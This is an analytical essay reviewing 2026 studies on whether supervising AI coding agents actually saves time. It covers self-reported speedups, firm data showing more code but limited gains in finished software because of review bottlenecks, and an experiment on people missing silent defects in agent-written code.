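Some developers in METR's second experiment struggled to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 13% when they had a side chat where they could continue the same task. Many of those building a web prototype wanted to use the wait for other programming, such as reviewing pull requests or directing another agent. Attention probably wandered more than the logs show, since one participant stayed on the agent's tab but picked up a phone.

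Overlapping sessions also make it hard for people to account for their time. Suppose a supervisor has three sessions open from two o'clock to three and answers questions in all of them. If they later recall the sessions one by one and add up the times, they get three hours. If they remember only the messages they typed, they may get twenty minutes. They actually worked for one hour, and there is no obvious way to divide it among the three tasks. METR's trials measured time per task, which has no clear meaning when sessions overlap.

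People also misremember how long their work took when no AI is involved, especially on long jobs. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, compared the hours that 33 programming students reported for their assignments with estimates from their keystroke logs. The students worked whenever they liked, mostly over several days. They reported a median of 1.45 hours for every hour worked. The 79% who had agreed that they could remember how long an assignment took were no more accurate than the rest.

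These were beginners doing homework, but most surveys about AI also rely on memory, unlike the time logs in METR's trials.

If developers misremember their hours with and without agents by the same percentage, their estimate of the speedup is unaffected. A job that takes six hours by hand and four with agents is 1.5 times as fast with agents. The ratio is still 1.5 if the developer remembers both times as 45% longer, but it rises to about 2.2 if the developer overstates only the hours by hand by that much.

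### Whether low effort feels like little time

That could happen if people judge time partly by effort. The closest experiments used an AI chatbot and tasks that take under five minutes, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked some people to predict how long such tasks would take and timed others doing them.

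| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time well, and nearly all of their error was in predicting their time with AI. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than they had predicted for the whole task.

Practice did not help, at least not quickly. In another of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Afterwards, those who had used AI were more inclined to think it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% in the other group.

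In a companion study of 1,237 people, reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI did not significantly change the overall time but lowered people's ratings of effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, but they did not test this, which would have required varying the effort while keeping the time constant. The people who made the predictions also hadn't just done the tasks, whereas a supervisor gives an estimate after a day's work.

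A survey of developers gives some reason to doubt a strong version of the idea that people infer how much time they saved from how easy the work felt. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from employees at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Technical staff reported that a coding agent had saved them a median of 10 hours in the past week. If the idea were right, those with a lighter mental load should have reported larger savings, but the two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11.

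Developers can also like a tool without believing that it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34. Each developer may still have somewhat overestimated the time saved because the work felt easy, which comparisons between people can't rule out.

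Supervising agents isn't always easy, either. In the JetBrains survey, 51% of technical users said agents had lowered their mental load, and 31% said agents had raised it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". If people judge time by effort, a tired supervisor might underestimate the time saved.

Psychologists don't agree on how mental load affects the sense of time. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* describes a 2010 meta-analysis in which the direction of the effect depended on whether people knew beforehand that they would have to judge the duration. The paper's own experiment did not reproduce this result. It is therefore hard to predict whether mental load would raise or lower a supervisor's time estimate.

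### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The evidence that agents change which tasks people do is much stronger. JetBrains staff gave 44 usable descriptions of work they had done in the past month only because an agent existed. About a third of these involved code or technologies they didn't know, and a quarter were tasks they would have put off or handed to someone else. Only one of the 44 respondents said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly.

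One task was a problem with type inference, which is how software works out what kind of data a piece of code handles. It would have taken weeks, "so we would never have picked it up". If an agent solves such a problem in a day, it works much faster than the developer would have, but it doesn't free up weeks for other work, because the developer would never have spent those weeks on the problem.

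This may help explain why reported savings rose with the variety of the work. The median reported saving was 3 hours for staff who used an agent only for coding, and 10 hours for those who also used it for two or more other activities, such as research or planning. However, 59% of respondents said that some of the week's work was experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value.

Kwa gives examples from METR of code that people would not have written by hand, such as a diagram of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He argues that such code must have some value, because a sensible person would skip a task that an agent makes 25 times as fast unless each hour it would have taken by hand is worth at least 4% of an hour of their ordinary coding. That minimum is low, and Kwa doubts that people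 always choose so sensibly, because writing code with AI is often fun.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students, and published the results in May. It tried to separate speed from value by asking one question about how much faster AI made their work and three about value, each framed differently. For example, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

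The median speed gain was 3 times, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the speed gain to be higher than the value gain, because people take on tasks that AI has made faster. In its example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without it, a speed gain of 3.9 times. But the website may add very little to the academic's research. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

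People's answers evidently depend on how the question is worded. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half as much value that month unaided. METR designed two of its value questions to match in this way, but the answers differed noticeably.

The difference between surveys is even larger. Working 3 times as fast for a 40-hour week means doing work that would have taken 120 hours, a saving of 80 hours. The JetBrains median saving of 10 hours implies working only 1.25 times as fast. The two surveys covered different people, and JetBrains asked about one tool at a time, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

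Developers can also report smaller time savings while their tools are improving. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year, even though coding agents improved over that time. The respondents may have differed between years, or developers may have started comparing their work with what they did using last year's agents instead of with what they did by hand.

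METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in its survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they answered more realistically because they knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated their speed. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that AI helps less with their work.

METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public output for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what agents could do seemed implausible. A fifth person seemed to have agents producing an impressive quantity of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or output than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. These checks cover only the most extreme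 answers, so they don't show how much a typical respondent exaggerated.

About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, but the response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey about it, so the medians are a poor guide to technical workers in general.

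The respondents' answers could be wrong even though most were consistent enough that METR removed only 10 people for poor data. Looking back, the median respondent estimated the value gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. Developers in METR's first trial believed they had a similar speed gain at about that time, but their recorded times showed a slowdown.

### An estimate from transcripts

The transcripts of coding sessions offer a way to estimate time savings without relying on people's memories. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, it calculated

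time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

METR measured the time people spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was active in several sessions, which avoids the double counting described earlier. METR used a language model to estimate, from a shortened transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. The model was told to leave out failed work and the effort of setting up agents.

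Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 and tended to be higher for people who ran more agents at once.

| Staff member | Average number of main agents running | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
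| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Running agents in parallel could well have caused some of this difference, because two agents can finish more in an hour than one. METR concludes that its first trial, in which developers completed tasks one at a time, may have understated what AI can do. But person A also wrote detailed plans that let agents work alone for an hour or more, and used Claude Code for far longer each day than anyone else. Seven people are too few to separate the effect of parallel work from that of other habits, or from a tendency to fill extra sessions with less valuable tasks.

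METR calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on the real productivity gain, meaning that the gain is probably lower. One reason is that people use agents for tasks they would not otherwise have done. METR had estimates for eight of one staff member's pull requests, and about three and a half of them were work the person would not have done without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time without AI. Person A's highest factor for a single transcript was 196, from a session in which an agent compared 23 software tools after two messages. The language model estimated that the comparison would have taken 785 minutes (about 13 hours) by hand, but few people would spend that long on it.

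The language model also tended to give longer times than people did. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with. It could count an abandoned session as a success, and it estimated times for a general engineer, although the staff were specialists in their own work. When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, they all gave lower figures than the transcript estimate. That estimate was probably too high, so their lower figures don't show that they underestimated the saving.

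Finally, the factor covers only work with Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as fast over the eight hours.

The measure of time with AI can also be wrong in either direction. A ten-second reply counts as ten minutes, which makes the factor too low. But half an hour spent reading a pull request without typing to the agent isn't counted at all, which makes the factor too high. The missing time could be substantial for supervisors who review carefully.

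### An afternoon with several agents

The speed gain from running agents in parallel depends heavily on what the supervisor counts. In an invented example, a supervisor spends 240 minutes of an afternoon running several agents and finishes six tasks that would have taken 90 minutes each by hand. The speed gain is (6 × 90) ÷ 240 = 2.25 times.

But two of the tasks are worth only a third as much as the others, so each counts as 30 minutes of ordinary work. The next week, the supervisor spends 90 minutes fixing faults in the code, and a colleague spends 60 minutes reviewing it.

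| What the calculation includes | Work done, in minutes of ordinary work | Time spent, in minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks at full value | 540 | 240 | 2.25 |
| Lower value of two tasks | 420 | 240 | 1.75 |
| Also the later rework | 420 | 330 | 1.27 |
| Also the colleague's review | 420 | 390 | 1.08 |

At the end of the afternoon, the supervisor could honestly report working 2.25 times as fast. They don't yet know about the rework, and most surveys wouldn't count the colleague's hour. The JetBrains question about hours saved, for instance, covered only the respondent's own time. In answer to a separate question, 55% of staff said they had handled colleagues' material they suspected AI had produced, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to report this than other staff (73% against 50%).

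The supervisor might have done better to skip the two minor tasks. If all six tasks took equal attention, each used 40 minutes of the afternoon, but the minor ones produced only 30 minutes' worth of work. This is easy to overlook because the minor tasks still took less than half as long as they would have by hand.

The last two rows assume that code written by hand would have needed no rework or review. If it had needed half as much of each, only 75 of the extra 150 minutes would be due to the agents, and the final ratio would be 1.33. The first row also depends on what counts as time spent. If the supervisor answered unrelated email for 60 of the 240 minutes while the agents worked, the speed gain could be 3 times instead of 2.25.

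The 90-minute estimate is the least reliable number, because nobody did the tasks by hand. If they would have taken 60 minutes each, the speed gain is 1.5 times and the final ratio is 0.72, a net loss. The afternoon breaks even at about 84 minutes per task, so a supervisor would have to estimate the manual time to within 7% to know whether the agents helped.

### Time records and random assignment

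A better study would start with a record that doesn't depend on memory. Hart and colleagues' keystroke method treats a pause of under 45 seconds as work and one of over two hours as a break, and assigns a probability to pauses in between. It suits people who write code by hand, but a supervisor may read for ten minutes without touching a key. Researchers would also need to record which window is open and occasionally ask what the person is doing, since someone with an agent on the screen may be looking at a phone. They should count each minute only once, and count later rework and colleagues' reviews towards the original task.

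Even a perfect time record can't show how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers need random assignment to estimate that. They could assign whole weeks instead of single tasks, so that overlapping sessions fall under the same condition and people have less opportunity to save tasks for a day when they can use agents. Participants would work without AI in some weeks, with one agent at a time in others, and with as many as they liked in the rest. If too many people refused to work without AI, comparing one agent with several would still show what working in parallel adds.

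To measure speed, the researchers would have to fix the list of tasks in advance. To measure value, they should let participants choose their tasks and have someone who doesn't know which condition applied judge the finished work about a month later. Participants would also estimate at the end of each week how many hours they had worked and saved, which would show whether running more agents makes their estimates less accurate.

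The smaller the true gain, the larger such a study must be. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, an engineer's weekly number of commits (saved sets of code changes) is typically about half or double their average. If the value of a week's work varies as much, a study would need about 12 weeks of work in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.25 times. To detect a gain of 1.08 times, it would need about 1,300 weeks in each condition, or a total of 100 people working for half a year.

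## Does more code become more finished software?

People supervising several agents see plenty of activity, such as finished sessions and pull requests waiting for approval. Unlike their estimates of time saved, this activity leaves records, so researchers can track how much of the code becomes released software. Two large studies have done this, and both found that agents increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software.

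### Code and finished work at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineering teams' work. The August version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted a tool with changes at firms that had not yet adopted one. They consider this difference-in-differences comparison fair because a firm's adoption date depends partly on how long its security checks and legal approval take, which probably has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

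They measured finished work with Jira, a program teams use to list their tasks. A team resolves a Jira "issue" once the code for it is in use, and an "epic" once a whole project or feature is complete.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Resolved issues and epics rose too little to distinguish from chance, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Older AI assistants had smaller effects on code, with 12% more lines, 9% more commits and 5% more pull requests. Of these three, only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

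The result for issues is consistent with no gain from agents, but also with a gain of 5% or 10%. It suggests that at most about half of the growth in pull requests resulted in more finished work.

A team's output could also rise without a change in the number of issues it resolves, if each issue involved more work. For example, if 100 issues would each have taken an engineer five hours without agents, and the next 100 would each have taken six, output has risen by 20%. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue. They found no evidence that the average predicted time changed after adoption, so larger issues probably don't explain the missing output. This method misses work that nobody listed as an issue, such as a small tool that an agent built on the side.

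In November, Chen and Stratton revised the paper with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new figures, which are more favourable to agents. The review figures in the August column come from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026).

| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
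|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time (to approval, in November) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The August version had ruled out an increase in resolved issues as large as 12%, but the new estimate is higher than that. The August limit evidently applied only to the firms and months in that data. Resolved issues still rose by less than half as much as pull requests.

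### Why the extra code waits for review

Chen and Stratton attribute much of the gap to code review. In the August data, the share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes nearly doubled, rising 12 percentage points from 13%. In the November data, the wait for a reviewer was 59.9% longer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

More pull requests could by themselves explain the longer waits. But reviewers also asked for more corrections, although the pull requests had not become significantly larger. Pipeline Mag infers that agents' code arrives less finished than people's code did. Firms may also have raised their standards. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-generated code caused outages, a new rule required a senior engineer to approve such code. Only one senior engineer could approve changes to the junior's project, and that engineer looked at the junior's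 work about once a week.

Firms did try to review more. The share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%, and nearly 80% of firms had AI review tools by March 2026, but those tools handled only 10.8% of pull requests. New staff can't quickly take on the extra reviews either, because reviewers need to know the code. According to Woodruff, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with 17.2% if firms had chosen reviewers at random.

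These reviewers became stricter, unlike the open-source reviewers described earlier, who approved agents' changes more readily over time. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers were stopping the extra faults. However, bug reports don't capture every fault, and the paper has no data on outages.

### From lines of code to releases

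*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, carry out instructions while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task, work on it alone and return a pull request.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did and who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They avoided a control group from the same year because some of those developers might have been using AI privately. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

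| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 |

A release is a version of the software that a developer publishes for others to use. Autonomous agents can't publish one, so their users' releases count under interactive agents. The last column is the sum of the separate effects. For commits, increases of 36%, 109% and 34% add up to an increase of about 180%, or 2.8 times the output without AI.

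People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase in commits, and people who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits. Both results are far below the 109% increase for interactive agents.

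To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. If the previous stage produces A times as much as before and people do the same amount of work, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In this formula, θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human work. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives multipliers of 1.30 for commits and 1.09 for releases, compared with measured values of 1.36 and 1.10.

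With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because people would still have to do the rest of the work. Agents do better than this because they also help at later stages, as when autonomous agents open pull requests themselves. The model is highly simplified, and Demirer and colleagues treat these values as suggestive.

The gains for individual developers on GitHub are much larger than those at Chen and Stratton's firms, partly because Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change. Someone who rarely writes code therefore counts as much as someone who writes it all day. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total number of commits rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active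 quarter 62% more, and a firm's total output depends mostly on its active developers.

The study also covers only public projects. According to Pipeline Mag, a later version of the study, covering more than 500,000 developers, estimates the combined effect at 240% for commits and 80% for projects, but still only 30% for releases.

### How a developer can produce more while the firm ships little more

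In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer mentions hearing that developers can now do a day's work in minutes. That could be true of their own part of the work, even if their firms release little more software than before.

Suppose ten developers each submit four pull requests a week, and each pull request takes a colleague an hour to review, for a total of 40 hours. With agents, each developer submits five, but these need more corrections and take 1.3 hours each to review, so reviewing all 50 would take 65 hours. If the team still spends 40 hours on reviews, it approves about 31 pull requests a week, down from 40. If it spends 55 hours, 15 more than before, it approves about 42, an increase of only about 5%, even though every developer can truthfully report producing 25% more.

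Whoever reviews the code has to do the extra work, and the person who ran the agents may never notice it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. They use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when generated code arrives without a clear reason for the change, evidence that it works, or a person who will take responsibility for it. They also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

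At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, some of the time that agents saved seems to have gone into reviewing. The November version of their paper estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. A supervisor who counts the pull requests their agents opened sees the saving in coding but misses the extra review.

### Reasons to expect a smaller gap

Firms may need time to reorganise before they benefit. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity at first and gained later. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. Firms may also be slow to discover where AI is useful. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 startups, those that learned how other firms had reorganised around AI found 44% more uses for it.

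In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 of the company's developers, reports that the company came close to the target in April 2026. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

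The company got this code merged by changing how it reviewed pull requests. Each reviewer handled about twice as many, automated tools began reviewing more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so quality did not visibly fall. But the company did not measure success by finished features, and merged pull requests are a less reliable sign of useful output when they are also the official target.

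LeadDev reports a similar result from a University of Chicago study. Organisations that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than comparable ones, and reverted changes did not rise significantly in the short run. This study also counted merged code, and it compared only 24 organisations with the agent to eight without it.

Finished software may also have become more valuable in ways that a count of issues doesn't measure. Jellyfish suggests that developers use some of the time they save to write more tests, review code more thoroughly and repair old code. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign of greater value to users in app stores. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before.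 The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Users may not have discovered good new apps yet, and app stores don't include the software that companies write for their own use, so we can infer little from this evidence about most professional supervisors.

Chen and Stratton also measured adoption by firm, so employees who didn't use the agents lowered the averages. If half of a firm's equally productive developers use agents and finish 16% more work, the firm as a whole finishes 8% more, which is consistent with the August data. Individual gains in finished work could therefore be well above 12%. But employees who didn't use agents lower the measured gain in code by the same proportion, so they can't explain why code grew so much more than finished work.

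### Telling a temporary bottleneck from a lasting one

Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model predicts that if reviewing continues at its current pace, software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If reviewing speeds up as quickly as coding, output will rise 341.4%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether review remains a bottleneck.

Finished work rose more in the later version of the paper, but we can't tell whether that was because firms had more time to adjust. The agents had also improved, and the sample of firms had changed. Better tools can matter more than practice. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains for Claude Code's earliest users stayed fairly steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

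Researchers could distinguish a temporary bottleneck from a lasting one by comparing firms in the same month, when all of them have access to the same models. Suppose firms that adopted agents two years ago resolve 30 more issues for every 100 extra pull requests, while firms that adopted them two months ago resolve only 10 more. That would suggest firms learn to remove the bottleneck, provided the early adopters weren't better organised from the start. If both groups resolve 10 more, and the figure stays there as the models improve, the bottleneck is probably lasting.

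Researchers would also need to confirm that review limits how much work gets finished. O'Reilly lists other steps that can delay software, including product decisions, design reviews and release processes. A firm could test the effect of review by giving randomly chosen teams more review hours from people who know their code. If those teams resolve more issues than the others, review was limiting them. If their pull requests merge sooner but they resolve no more issues, something else is limiting them, perhaps deciding what to build.

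The teams would have to record outages and later repairs for at least several months. Otherwise, a team that removed the bottleneck by reviewing well would look the same as one that started approving code without reading it.

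## Do supervisors know when they have missed a defect?

A supervisor who approves faulty code may not find out for months, so it is hard to tell from ordinary work whether supervisors suspect at the time that they might have missed something. Researchers can test this by planting defects in code, having people check it, and then asking how sure they are that it is correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants working with a coding agent failed to fix most of the silent defects. In most of those cases, they were confident that the code met all its requirements.

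### The experiment

The 36 participants each did six short Python tasks. In each task, they read a list of requirements and had the agent write one function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The function had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could submit it. The researchers warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality and might miss some requirements.

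The researchers also controlled the agent's first output. Of each participant's six tasks, two came back with correct code, two with a silent defect, and two with a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second. After every task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements, and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

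In the billing task, the function had to calculate each member's total from a list of charges. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them. Whether a test reveals this error depends on which charges the test includes, as these invented amounts show.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code | Reveals the defect? |
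|---|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $60 | $60 | $60 | No |
| An approved charge of $60 and a cancelled one of $25 | $60 | $60 | No |
| An approved charge of $60 and a refund of $60 | $0 | $60 | Yes |

Someone could run the first two tests many times with different amounts and grow more confident that the code is correct, even though it overcharges every member who gets a refund.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks.

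| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
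| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

In the conflicts task, the code compared two times with `<=` instead of `<`, so a class that ended at ten o'clock and another that started at ten in the same room became one long class. The overall rate of 39% would have been much lower with more defects like this one and higher with more like the billing defect, so it is a poor estimate of the share of silent defects developers catch in general. The confidence ratings are more informative because they changed little from task to task.

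### Confidence and thoroughness

Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Their confidence averaged about 4.2 when they had fixed the defect and 4.0 when they had not.

High confidence was thus weak evidence that the code was correct on these tasks. Even if everyone who fixed a defect had also given a rating of 4 or 5, 34 of the 62 high ratings (55%) would have been for code that was still wrong.

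In ordinary work, a confident supervisor will be right much more often, because most code has no silent defect. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them contain a silent defect, and the supervisor catches 20 of the 50. A supervisor who feels sure of every change they accept is right 97% of the time, but their confidence doesn't help them find the 30 faulty changes they accepted.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for the ones they didn't. The clearest comparison comes from the 16 people who fixed one silent defect but not the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Ten of them rated themselves more thorough on that task, and only one less thorough.

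People's ratings of their own thoroughness are informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. But people who gave high ratings overall had not checked significantly more than people who gave low ones, so a manager could not use the ratings to decide which of two supervisors is more careful.

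A thoroughness rating may also be unable to warn anyone of a missed defect. Participants gave the rating at the end of the task, and someone who has just found and fixed a fault has good reason to think they checked well. The finding may partly mean that people know when they have succeeded.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into correcting and retesting the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the missed defects. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably identify participants who were about to miss a defect.

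People who often delegated work to AI were no more thorough than the rest and fixed no more of the defects. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues add that less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

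### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants ran an example, questioned the agent, or did something else beyond the required checks. The researchers went through the logs to find out why these extra steps so often failed.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
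| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The most common failure was making only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. These checks take effort and can make people feel they have been careful. One participant said of the example and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

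Participants did much better when they thought about what could go wrong in the specific task. One noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements mentioned them, and wrote a test that did. The test failed, exposing the defect. Participants produced evidence of this kind in 35 cases and fixed the defect in 26 of them, compared with only 2 of the other 36.

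Five times, however, a participant had output on the screen that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the billing task, an equivalent mistake would be seeing a total of $60 after a full refund and moving on. A log of the tests the person ran would still make the review look excellent.

These results complicate the view that people miss defects because they stop checking automation that usually works. Participants had only a few tasks and nothing else to do, and nearly all of them did check. Many of the misses happened because participants didn't know what to test, so more of the same checking would not have prevented them.

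### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some had noticed that their checking had lapsed only when something went obviously wrong. One said that discovering that an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore expected participants to check more carefully after a blatant defect.

Overall, participants did not become better at finding silent defects after seeing a blatant one. They fixed about four in ten whether the blatant defect came earlier or later in the round. But when the blatant defect came first, they fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the next task, compared with 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

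One interpretation is that a failure makes people more careful, and a single success is enough to make them relax again. If so, an agent that seldom fails visibly would give its supervisor few reminders to look closely. But the evidence is weak, because the 9% comes from only six people and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The difference did remain after adjusting for task difficulty.

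The 9% is also much lower than this explanation predicts. If the extra care had merely worn off, participants should have gone back to fixing about 39% of the defects, as they did before they had seen any failure in the round. The researchers call the result suggestive.

### After feedback

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%).

They were no more likely to make additional checks in the second round, since over 90% had already done so in the first. But they learned more from checking, recognising 54% of the silent defects, up from 31% in the first round. They also chose more relevant tests, although that increase could have been due to chance.

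Seeing the results of the first round may have caused this. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". That result was useful feedback, but it also hinted at how the experiment worked. Practice with the software could also have helped. Everyone saw their results, so there is no comparison group without feedback.

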